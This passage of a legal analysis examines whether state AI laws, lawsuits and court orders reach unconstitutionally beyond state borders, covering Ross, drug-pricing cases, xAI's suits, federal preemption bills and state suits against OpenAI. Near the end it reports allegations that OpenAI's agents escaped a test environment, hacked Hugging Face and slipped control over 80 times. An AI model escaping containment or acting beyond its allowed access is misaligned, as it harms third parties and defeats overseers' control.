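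The footnote doesn't settle how little connection is too little, or which part of the Constitution the limit comes from. The source could matter a great deal, because Congress can allow state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid, but it may not be able to waive a limit that comes from the equality of the states. Days after the ruling, *Extraterritorial state statutes and the emerging horizontal separation of powers doctrine* (Dynar, 2023) described the opinions as a trail for future lawsuits. Adi Dynar works for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which had backed the pork producers.

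The company in the epilepsy case could hardly use this argument, since it signed up the woman in Georgia directly. A developer with no dealings with Georgia that licensed its model to an Ohio start-up would have a better chance if the start-up's chatbot later hurt a Georgian.

### Generic drugs

Since *Ross*, lower courts have disagreed most clearly over state regulation of generic drug prices. Manufacturers sell these drugs in bulk to national wholesalers and don't control where the pills end up. A state that wants to stop steep price increases for its residents may therefore have to regulate a sale between companies in two other states. In 2018, a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit struck down a Maryland law because it regulated such sales.

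Minnesota's law bars manufacturers from imposing excessive price increases on generic drugs sold to consumers in the state. In *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, upheld a preliminary injunction against the law. Minnesota admitted that it could penalize a Colorado manufacturer for the price it charged a New Jersey distributor if the drugs later reached Minnesota. The court compared the case to *Edgar* and held that *Ross* had preserved the older rule against controlling prices in other states, which a law can break without discriminating against anyone. The O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* calls the ruling one of the first major appellate decisions on extraterritoriality since *Ross*. The court declined to rehear the case in August 2025, according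 to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025).

A federal judge in Illinois reached the opposite result on a similar law in 2025 and refused to block it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judge reasoned that California had regulated sales inside the state because of what happened earlier on farms elsewhere, while Illinois regulated sales elsewhere because of what happened later inside the state. The judge concluded that *Ross* did not decide whether a state may do what Illinois did. But the Illinois law did not favour local businesses, and the judge thought that *Ross* had undermined the older decisions against such laws.

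The manufacturers appealed to the Seventh Circuit. In a supporting brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the law restricts sales between companies outside Illinois solely because someone might resell the drugs there (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul*, 2026). Illinois filed its answer in July 2026, according to the docket in Georgetown Law's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul*, and the appeal was still pending at the end of August. In a separate case, the drug maker Amgen is making a dormant Commerce Clause argument against Colorado's limit of $600 per 50 mg on payments for Enbrel, which treats autoimmune diseases.

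Gun makers have had less success than drug makers. In *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit rejected a dormant Commerce Clause challenge to a New York law that lets officials and injured people sue gun companies whose reckless conduct endangers the public in the state, even if the companies do business elsewhere. AI liability resembles the gun law more than the drug laws. A Georgia negligence verdict would make an AI company pay for an injury in Georgia, but it would not set the terms of any sale between two other states.

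The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. As of 31 August 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed *Ross* as the Court's latest discussion of extraterritoriality. In June, the Court asked the federal government whether to hear a challenge to an Oregon law on disclosing drug prices (Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). The drug makers object that the law forces them to justify their prices and could expose their trade secrets. These objections concern speech and property more than interstate commerce.

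### Whether a website can tell where its users are

In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge in New York blocked a state law against sending minors sexual material online. The judge accepted that a website could not tell a reader in New York from a reader in Ohio, so a publisher could obey New York's law only by changing its site for everyone. She also compared the internet to railways and highways, which need uniform rules. By 2004, federal appeals courts had used similar reasoning against laws in New Mexico, Vermont and Virginia.

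Websites can now usually estimate where their visitors are, and some later decisions reflect this. In *Greater Los Angeles Agency on Deafness v. CNN* (2014), the Ninth Circuit rejected CNN's argument that a California captioning requirement would regulate its website everywhere, because CNN could limit the captions to visitors from California. In *Online Merchants Guild v. Cameron* (2021), sellers on Amazon complained that Kentucky's limits on price increases controlled their prices nationwide, because Amazon allowed only one national price. The Sixth Circuit answered that the single price was Amazon's choice.

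Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that *Pataki* rests on outdated facts. Platforms can now estimate users' locations, verify their identities and turn features on or off by state, so different state laws need not force a company to redesign its product nationwide. AI companies already adapt their products to different countries' privacy laws. The essay notes that *Pataki* never held that all state regulation of the internet was unconstitutional.

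Its main evidence that the courts have changed their view is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify users' ages. The Court distinguished today's internet from the "then-nascent" internet of its earlier cases. But *Paxton* was a First Amendment case about whether Texas's interest in protecting children justified the burden on adults' access to lawful speech. The Court did not decide whether the law regulated conduct in other states or burdened interstate commerce.

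Judges can still rely on the same facts about technology in a Commerce Clause case. If a website can check ages in Texas, it is hard to argue that it can't treat Texans differently from other users. Pornhub's owner did so in 2024, when it blocked visitors from Texas instead of complying with the law. But *Paxton* did not address measures that a company cannot limit to one state. An age check is a product-level measure, and the ability to locate users would not help a developer that had to train a different model for Texas.

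### The case against state AI laws

Kevin Frazier, the Texas scholar who thinks that states regulate the whole country when they regulate training, made a constitutional version of the argument to a House subcommittee in September 2025. That month, Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy made a similar case for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and could benefit if courts strike these laws down. Combined, the argument has four premises:

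1. The states are equal, so a state with a large market has no more right than a small one to govern people elsewhere.
2. A state rule on training affects the whole country, because developers cannot train a separate model for each state.
3. *Ross* does not protect such rules, because the pork producers had choices that AI developers lack.
4. The rules cost the rest of the country far more than they benefit the state.

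They conclude that states should regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave model development to Congress. Frazier accepts that states may police deceptive practices, and Perault and Ramaswamy give fraud and discrimination as examples.

Frazier (2025) argues in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* that a state's economic power gives it no authority over people elsewhere. This premise is true, but it doesn't support his conclusion. Gorsuch used the same principle of equal sovereignty to defend Proposition 12. If California could not set rules for sales in its own market because that market is so large, it would have less power than Wyoming.

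Frazier also argues that the Constitution reserves matters of national stability to the federal government, so the lack of a federal AI law doesn't invite the states to act. This would be a much broader limit on the states than the Supreme Court recognizes. Under *Ross*, the Commerce Clause alone rarely keeps the states out of a whole field, and only when a lack of uniformity would impede the flow of interstate goods. The threat of bioweapons is a better reason for Congress to pass a law than for a court to block state laws when Congress hasn't acted.

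The second premise holds mainly for the initial training run. The Harvard Law Review essay gives a good answer for features that a company can switch off by state, but it hardly discusses training. It says existing state AI laws don't require nationwide design choices as a condition of doing business in a state. That fairly describes most laws now in force, but it wouldn't help a state that passed a training rule.

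On the third premise, Frazier argues that "a pig is a pig", while a model trained to one state's rules differs from a model trained to another's. He adds that Proposition 12 did not force producers to change their entire process or the product itself. The distinction is weaker than it sounds, because Kavanaugh thought producers would find it nearly impossible to separate pigs by destination, and they still lost. The law's validity also depended on whether the burden fell on the interstate market, not on how the pork tasted.

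Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, go through the choices that the pork producers had:

- **Leaving the state.** A pork producer can stop selling in California. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can't keep the model out of New York.
- **Separating the product.** A developer can't write a safety plan that covers only the risks in one state.
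- **Raising prices.** Many AI products are free, so the developer has no price to raise.

The point about downloadable models is the strongest, because their developers could have to obey a state they had tried to avoid. Four justices took seriously a similar allegation about farmers who didn't want to sell in California. The safety plan is a weaker example, since one plan can satisfy every state that requires one. Perault and Ramaswamy admit that a judge might treat giving products away as just a preferred way of doing business, which *Exxon* doesn't protect.

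They also emphasize the costs to small companies, many of which have no lawyers on staff. They cite a study that found Europe's privacy law cut small companies' profits by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%. That may be a good policy argument, but a court would ask about harm to the interstate market, not to small firms in particular. Their examples are also out of date, because they wrote before New York amended the RAISE Act and Colorado replaced its 2024 law. The heaviest duties in the frontier laws now fall only on large developers.

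The fourth premise depends on evidence that neither side provides. Perault and Ramaswamy doubt that audits, protocols and disclosures make anyone safer, and think these requirements could divert effort from more useful safety work. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that courts must consider each law's actual burdens and benefits, not assume that a patchwork of state laws is harmful. The *Pike* test favours the state here, because the challenger must show that the burden is clearly excessive, and a lack of proof that audits work would probably not be enough.

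### Which AI laws are most exposed

Duties to check ages or remind users that they are talking to a machine are the least vulnerable to a dormant Commerce Clause challenge. Georgia's chatbot law, for example, will regulate a service offered to people in Georgia, and a company can limit its changes to those users or stop serving them. None of these duties favours local companies, and the cost of an on-screen notice is unlikely to count as a substantial burden. The argument would change if two states required incompatible notices for the same user. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule on truck mudguards partly because another state required a different kind, so truckers might have to change them on the way. The chatbot laws described earlier do not conflict in this way.

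The duty to publish a safety framework, as in California, New York and Illinois, is somewhat more open to challenge. A company can't confine the framework to one state, and the framework may describe work done entirely elsewhere. California's and Illinois's duties have no stated geographic limit, so a developer with no connection to either state could rely on *Edgar*, but few if any covered developers are in that position. Writing one document for all three states isn't a heavy burden for a covered developer, and the laws leave it largely free to decide what the document promises.

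Framework laws probably face a greater risk under the First Amendment, because they require companies to speak. Perault and Ramaswamy point to Ninth Circuit decisions against mandatory disclosures by social media companies. If the Supreme Court takes the Oregon drug case, its ruling could matter to AI developers even if it doesn't address the Commerce Clause.

A rule on how companies train their models is the most exposed to a dormant Commerce Clause challenge. Suppose Georgia wanted developers to remove from their training data any text that encourages people to stop taking prescribed medicine. It could forbid companies to offer Georgians a model trained on such text. This would closely resemble Proposition 12, which allows a sale in California only if the producer followed certain practices elsewhere. Or Georgia could penalize any developer whose model eventually reached a Georgian, even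 through another company's product. The developer could then be punished for work in California and a licensing deal in Ohio, much like the Colorado drug manufacturer that sold to a New Jersey distributor. The Eighth Circuit might extend its drug ruling to such a law, although that ruling was about prices.

Even the version modelled on Proposition 12 could face a serious *Pike* claim, because the developer would probably retrain its model for everyone. A safety law might be easier to challenge on this ground than a law about cruelty to animals. Barrett voted against the pork producers because she thought courts can't weigh money against moral judgments, but she would have let their claim proceed if the burdens and benefits had been comparable. A judge can more easily compare the cost of retraining with the number of injuries it prevents. If Barrett agreed, she and the four justices who voted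 to send the pork case back would have formed a majority on the 2023 Court for letting the challenge proceed. The developer would still have to prove that the cost was clearly excessive, which would be difficult if the rule prevented many serious injuries.

Georgia could reduce the risk by regulating chatbots' answers instead of their training. A law could require that chatbots offered in Georgia not encourage users there to stop taking prescribed medicine. A developer could comply by retraining the model, filtering its answers to Georgians, or not offering the chatbot in Georgia. If it retrained the model for the whole country, that would be its own decision, just as Amazon's single national price was Amazon's decision.

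## Lawsuits and federal bills against state AI laws

Few of the constitutional arguments against state AI laws have reached a judge. Since the end of 2025, xAI has sued three states over their laws, and the federal government has tried to displace such laws through lawsuits, grant conditions and legislation.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. According to its text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), several parts of the government have work to do:

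- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must list the state laws it considers onerous and, as far as federal law allows, deny those states part of the money left in a federal broadband programme.
- Agencies must consider giving some grants only to states that promise not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
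- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices displaces state laws that make developers alter a model's truthful answers.
- Two presidential advisers must draft a bill that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The Justice Department created the task force on 9 January 2026. No other agency met the order's March deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

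Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) points out that the order displaces no state law by itself. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, but not to a president's instructions alone. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas could keep applying its own limits on repeated appeals, even though President George W. Bush had told state courts to reconsider the cases of Mexican prisoners who had not learned of their right to contact their consulate. The Court found that no statute or treaty gave the president power to override those limits.

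Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law, but only with power that Congress gave them. Congress put the Federal Communications Commission in charge of communication by wire and radio, and its authority over AI models is doubtful. A Federal Trade Commission policy statement would only set out the agency's opinion, and a judge would still have to find that the state law conflicts with federal law.

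The task force therefore has to win in court like anyone else. It can sue a state, join a company's lawsuit, or file a statement of the government's view. It can argue that a state law violates the dormant Commerce Clause, since the order mentions laws that "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce".

The grant conditions could have a quicker effect, because a state that needs the money might agree not to enforce its law. But state officials do not control private lawsuits, so if Oregon agreed, a teenager could probably still sue under its chatbot law. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are more vulnerable to this pressure because they rely almost entirely on officials to enforce them.

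### Colorado: a claim about out-of-state reach

On 9 April 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which was due to take effect on 30 June. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims. xAI argued, among other things, that the law would force it to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice, that its key terms were too vague, and that it unfairly exempted AI used to increase diversity.

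xAI also objected that the law applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, wherever the interaction took place, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* reports that xAI based this claim on the Commerce Clause and the horizontal separation of powers, the theory that Justice Gorsuch's footnote in the pork case left open.

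The argument is strongest when only a person's legal residence connects a decision to Colorado. For example, a Coloradan might spend a year in Texas and apply for a job there, and the Texan employer might reject her using software from a California company. That case resembles *Edgar*, in which Illinois had tried to regulate share sales in other states. But a Denver landlord screening Denver tenants is plainly a matter for Colorado. A judge could have protected companies in cases like the Texas one and left the rest of the law in place, or avoided the constitutional question by presuming that the legislature meant to regulate only events in Colorado.

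The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, and the court agreed. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI. In its complaint, which was based on equal protection, the department argued that the law distorted models' answers and required developers to discriminate by race, sex and religion, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026).

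The Justice Department may not have brought a Commerce Clause claim for a procedural reason. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join private equal protection suits that are important enough to the public, but no similar statute covers the Commerce Clause.

The court did not rule on either claim. xAI agreed to wait for Weiser to finish writing rules under the law before asking for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law during the lawsuit, and Weiser agreed not to enforce the law against xAI in the meantime (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). On 27 April, a magistrate judge barred penalties against xAI under the law for anything it did up to two weeks after a decision on the injunction.

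Colorado then repealed the law and replaced it on 14 May (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). Courts generally won't decide whether a repealed law was constitutional, but a company could make a similar objection to the new law because it also protects Colorado's consumers. In July, Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported that a new federal proposal still singled out the repealed law.

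### California: a claim about forced disclosure

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The law makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data on twelve topics, such as where the data came from and whether it includes personal information. It applies to any covered system that Californians can use, including free ones, and has no minimum company size.

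xAI could have argued that the law regulates training in other states, but it didn't. It relied on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. The company says that California is compelling it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that publishing its data sources would amount to taking its trade secrets.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. Governments have more freedom to regulate commercial speech than political speech. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would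 eventually win, since evidence might show that the summaries are of little use or that the law requires more than necessary.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. For now, developers must still publish the summaries, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over.

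The appeal also matters for California's frontier law, SB 53, which makes developers publish safety frameworks. Both laws force companies to describe how they build their models. A ruling that treats the training summaries as ordinary product information would also help the state defend the framework requirement, although a framework contains more judgment and opinion than a list of data sources.

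### Minnesota: an injunction without reasons

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the state's ban on fake nude image services took effect. It argues that the ban restricts too much lawful speech. According to Constantin (2026), in *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*, xAI also complains that a service is liable even if it neither knew nor intended that a user would make a forbidden image. The company says that it already prohibits such images and has sued users who made them.

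The Justice Department filed a statement in August that took no side on the injunction. It argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry. But a state law can normally go further than a federal one unless Congress has decided otherwise.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. He wrote that xAI would have sued sooner than almost three months after the law passed if it had really feared irreparable harm, as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He also thought the public interest and the balance of harms favoured the state "steeply". AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

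The Eighth Circuit reversed the practical result on 2 October by granting xAI an injunction for the duration of its appeal (Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026)). It did so in a single sentence, without explanation (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)). In February, the same court had let Minnesota keep enforcing a law on election deepfakes because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)). The judges may have thought xAI's three-month delay was much more excusable, or that its free speech argument was strong, but it is hard to tell without their reasons.

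The injunction may be narrower than news reports suggest when they describe the whole law as on hold. xAI sued only the attorney general and asked for protection only for itself. If the order grants what xAI asked for, Ellison can still act against other companies, and a Minnesotan whose face appears in a fake nude image can still sue xAI for damages. xAI would then have to raise its First Amendment argument as a defense.

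Companies struggle to block private lawsuits in advance because they don't know who will sue. Texas had an abortion law that private plaintiffs enforced, and in *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021) the Supreme Court mostly refused to let clinics challenge it before someone had sued them. A state AI law with a private right of action can therefore remain partly enforceable after a court has stopped officials from enforcing it.

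xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota before the September ruling, and the judge considered the change when he assessed the need for emergency relief (eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*). That would make it harder for xAI to argue later that the ban forces it to redesign its product for the whole country.

### No ruling yet on extraterritorial reach

No court appears to have decided whether a state AI law reaches too far outside the state. Only the Colorado suit raised the question, and Colorado repealed the law before a court could decide it.

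Companies have good reason to start with the First Amendment, because a state usually has to justify restricting speech based on its content, whereas in a *Pike* claim the company has the burden of proof.

Challengers can also argue that a state AI law conflicts with an existing federal statute. In August 2025, a federal judge in California struck down a state law that required large platforms to block certain election deepfakes because it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 statute that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 would probably help the chatbot company in Georgia much less, since the chatbot produced the advice itself.

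### Ceilings, floors and temporary bars

Congress could settle many of these disputes by passing a law that defines how far states may regulate AI. It could set a ceiling, which would stop states from requiring more than federal law does, or a floor, which would let them require more but not less. Or it could bar states from enforcing their AI laws for some years, with or without a federal standard in their place.

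| Federal rule | Georgia's chatbot law | The Georgia woman's negligence suit |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Displaced where it asks for more than federal law | Possibly barred, depending on the wording |
| Floor | Stays, if at least as strict | Continues |
| Temporary bar | Unenforceable until the bar ends | Probably continues, if the bar spares general laws |

The wording matters a great deal for lawsuits like hers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery. Congress had forbidden states to impose any "requirement" on such devices that differed from federal requirements, and the Supreme Court held that this ban covered negligence claims as well as statutes. A jury that finds a catheter badly designed in effect requires a different design. If Congress used the same word in an AI law, the company could argue that a Georgia verdict is a forbidden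 requirement. Suing in California instead wouldn't help her, because courts in every state must apply the federal statute.

Congress can protect such suits with a savings clause, which says that the federal law leaves them in place, but courts may still reject them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her car had no airbag. The federal car safety statute had a savings clause, but the Supreme Court rejected the suit 5–4. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other devices, and a verdict requiring airbags would have defeated that policy.

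A federal minimum standard leaves much more room for state tort law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician had lost part of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug incorrectly. The drug maker argued that federal regulators had approved its warning label, but the Supreme Court upheld the damages a Vermont jury had awarded her because the company could have strengthened the warning without breaking federal law. Similarly, an AI developer that met a federal minimum could usually have done more without breaking federal law.

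In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation" on AI for ten years. The Senate considered a version tied to broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the provision.

The moratorium would probably have spared most ordinary tort suits. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued over the lack of a propeller guard after his wife fell from a boat, hit its propeller and died. The Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state boating rules, which mentioned only "a law or regulation", didn't block his suit. The House text also exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, and negligence law fits that description fairly well.

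Among laws written specifically for AI, the bar would have favored those that limit liability over those that make it easier to sue. It exempted laws whose main purpose was to remove obstacles to AI, so a liability shield like Wyoming's could have survived. People could not have used their right to sue under California's chatbot law for a decade, and a court might have found California's ban on defendants blaming an autonomous AI unenforceable for the same period.

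The administration's proposal, published in March 2026, asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. States could still enforce general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection, but could not penalize developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. That limit could affect the victims' families who blame OpenAI for helping the Florida State University gunman, depending on whether a court decides that damages count as a penalty. The woman in Georgia should be unaffected, since nobody misused the chatbot to hurt her.

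In June 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation described yet another bill as "the latest attempt at federal preemption".

By December, the leading proposals in Congress were closer to federal minimum standards. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. A developer with that approval would have an argument like Medtronic's, but a clause preserving stronger state laws would weaken it considerably.

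The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That might help someone whose computer an AI agent broke into, but it probably wouldn't help the woman in Georgia, who was the chatbot's user, so she would still depend on state law.

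## When one state's court order would bind a developer everywhere

A state law that protects only the state's own residents can still lead to a court order that affects the whole country. Florida's law against unfair and deceptive business practices protects Florida consumers. In September 2026, in a lawsuit that relies partly on that law, the state's attorney general asked a judge in rural Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. OpenAI could block Florida's teenagers from ChatGPT without affecting other states, but halting a model's development would affect users in every state.

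### Eleven lawsuits from 2026

| Who sued | Legal basis | What they want, besides money | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, in June | Deceptive-practices law, negligence, product liability, public nuisance | No new models without independent guardrails; no ChatGPT for Florida's minors | In state court; no reported ruling on the September motion |
| Eight states, on 14 October | Consumer-protection laws; some add privacy or tort claims | Changes to ChatGPT, deletion of data; some want limits on self-improving models | Eight separate state cases, at an early stage |
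| Four nonprofits, on 12 November | California's Unfair Competition Law | A halt to the most advanced AI development at five companies | No ruling or response by 13 November |
| California, on 16 November | Unfair Competition Law, public nuisance | Changes to OpenAI's practices | Recently filed |

In June, the Florida Attorney General asked for damages, penalties, and orders against misleading statements and the collection of young children's data, but not yet for a halt. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, and a federal judge sent it back in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). Later that month, Florida filed its motion for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state cited several incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents had escaped control. In the best known, in July, agents got out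 of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, describes the motion as a request to restrict how the chatbot operates in Florida. That description fits most of the motion, such as the demand to keep minors off the service, but not the demand about developing new models.

Judges hesitate to grant temporary orders that go beyond the final order the plaintiff seeks. Florida can answer that it already objects in its complaint to OpenAI offering a product "without adequate safety testing". Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026) that the attorney general has broad standing under the state's consumer laws. Standing lets the attorney general sue, but it doesn't settle how much the judge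 can order.

Eight states sued OpenAI in October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) explains that the attorneys general filed separately to try their cases before local juries, and that some of the orders they want could halt advanced testing until OpenAI adopts specific safeguards. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the demands would restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values.

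Consumer law applies to OpenAI's testing only indirectly. Arizona, for example, alleges that the company deceived consumers by failing to secure its test environments and hiding the hacking that followed. If the wrong is deception, the obvious remedy is to make OpenAI tell the truth about its tests. A judge would need a further reason to stop the tests, such as a finding that they are unfair to consumers or a public nuisance.

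The four nonprofits' suit has the broadest aim. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on company leaders' warnings that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence among the practices the groups call unlawful.

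In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this law's requirement of lost money or property by spending staff time and resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The nonprofits may therefore meet that requirement. A bigger obstacle is that California judges may decline to issue orders under this law when doing so would require them to decide complex policy questions better left to legislators or regulators, such as whether to freeze an industry.

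California's suit concerns one company and a more specific failure. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants the company to give up profits from these practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

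### Damages and punishment

Compensation for a state's own residents has the least legal reach outside that state. If a Georgia jury awards the woman in the epilepsy case $400,000 for her broken hip, the company must pay for an injury that happened in Georgia. The company may then retrain its model for everyone, but the court has not ordered it to.

Punitive damages and civil penalties raise a harder problem because they punish the company for its conduct, much of which may have affected people elsewhere. The Supreme Court set the main limit in *BMW v. Gore* (1996). Ira Gore bought a new BMW in Alabama for about $40,750 and learned nine months later that the company had repainted it after minor damage. The repainting had cost $601, and BMW's national policy was not to tell buyers about repairs costing up to 3% of a car's price. The jury awarded Gore $4,000 for the car's lower value and $4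 million in punitive damages.

BMW had sold 983 repainted cars as new nationwide, only 14 of them in Alabama. Gore's lawyer multiplied $4,000 by about 1,000 cars to reach $4 million. The same calculation for Alabama alone would have given $56,000. BMW pointed out that its policy was legal in roughly 25 states with laws on the subject.

The Alabama Supreme Court cut the punitive award to $2 million, and the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was still grossly excessive. Alabama could protect its own consumers, but it could not punish BMW to change what the company lawfully did in other states. The Court also considered how blameworthy BMW had been, the 500-to-1 ratio of punitive damages to harm, and the much smaller fines that Alabama's statutes allowed. On remand, the Alabama court reduced the punitive award to $50,000.

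In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court extended the limit. Curtis Campbell caused a fatal crash in Utah, and State Farm, his insurer, refused to settle for the policy limit. A jury then found him liable for more than three times that amount. He sued State Farm for bad faith, and his lawyers used the case to attack its claims practices nationwide over 20 years. The Utah Supreme Court approved $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed 6–3, holding that a state can't punish conduct that may have been lawful where it occurred and generally has no legitimate interest in punishing unlawful acts elsewhere either. Jurors may consider out-of-state conduct as evidence that the company acted deliberately, but only if it is connected to the plaintiff's own injury. The Utah Supreme Court later reduced the punitive award to about $9 million.

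These cases wouldn't protect the chatbot company from punishment for what it did to the woman in Georgia. In *Gore*, the Court objected to punishing conduct that had "no impact on Alabama or its residents", but the company's training decisions in California seriously affected her. Her lawyer could show the jury internal emails from San Francisco in which staff discussed the risk, but could not ask the jury to multiply her damages by the number of users hurt in all fifty states.

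The same reasoning should apply to civil penalties, since *Gore* refers to economic sanctions in general. Penalties can still be enormous when a state counts only its own residents. If a court found one wilful violation for each of a million Floridian users, Florida's limit of $10,000 per violation would allow penalties of up to $10 billion, although the constitutional ban on excessive fines might reduce that. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) counts about 80 tort and state suits against OpenAI and reports that Meta settled a social media case for $16.7 billion in August. A company facing sums like these may change its product everywhere, even if each court punishes only local harm.

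Before the judgment in *BMW v. Gore*, BMW had tried to avoid selling repainted cars in Alabama and two other states, while still selling them elsewhere. After the $4 million verdict, it began telling buyers across the country about every repair.

### What a court can order about a model trained elsewhere

A court that has personal jurisdiction over a company can order it to act outside the state. In *Massie v. Watts* (1810), the Supreme Court let a court in Kentucky order a man to hand over land in Ohio. The Kentucky court couldn't itself change who owned the land, but it could punish the man if he disobeyed. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch* (1952), the Supreme Court held that a federal judge in Texas could stop a local man from selling fake Bulova watches in Mexico City. Mexico had already cancelled his trademark, so the order did not conflict with Mexican policy.

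A Florida judge could therefore order OpenAI to change something it does in San Francisco. Whether the judge should do so depends on what the order is meant to prevent, and three kinds of order are possible.

The first kind of order regulates the service in Florida. A judge could require warnings for users in Florida or keep minors there off ChatGPT, and the company could make both changes for that state alone. Similarly, in the case about Atlanta brokers who recorded their clients' calls, the California Supreme Court allowed an injunction covering calls with people in California.

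The second kind of order sets conditions for entering the state's market. The judge could bar OpenAI from offering Floridians any model that outside experts have not checked. Such an order would resemble California's pork law, which the Supreme Court upheld. OpenAI could then have its models checked, keep an older model in Florida, or leave the state.

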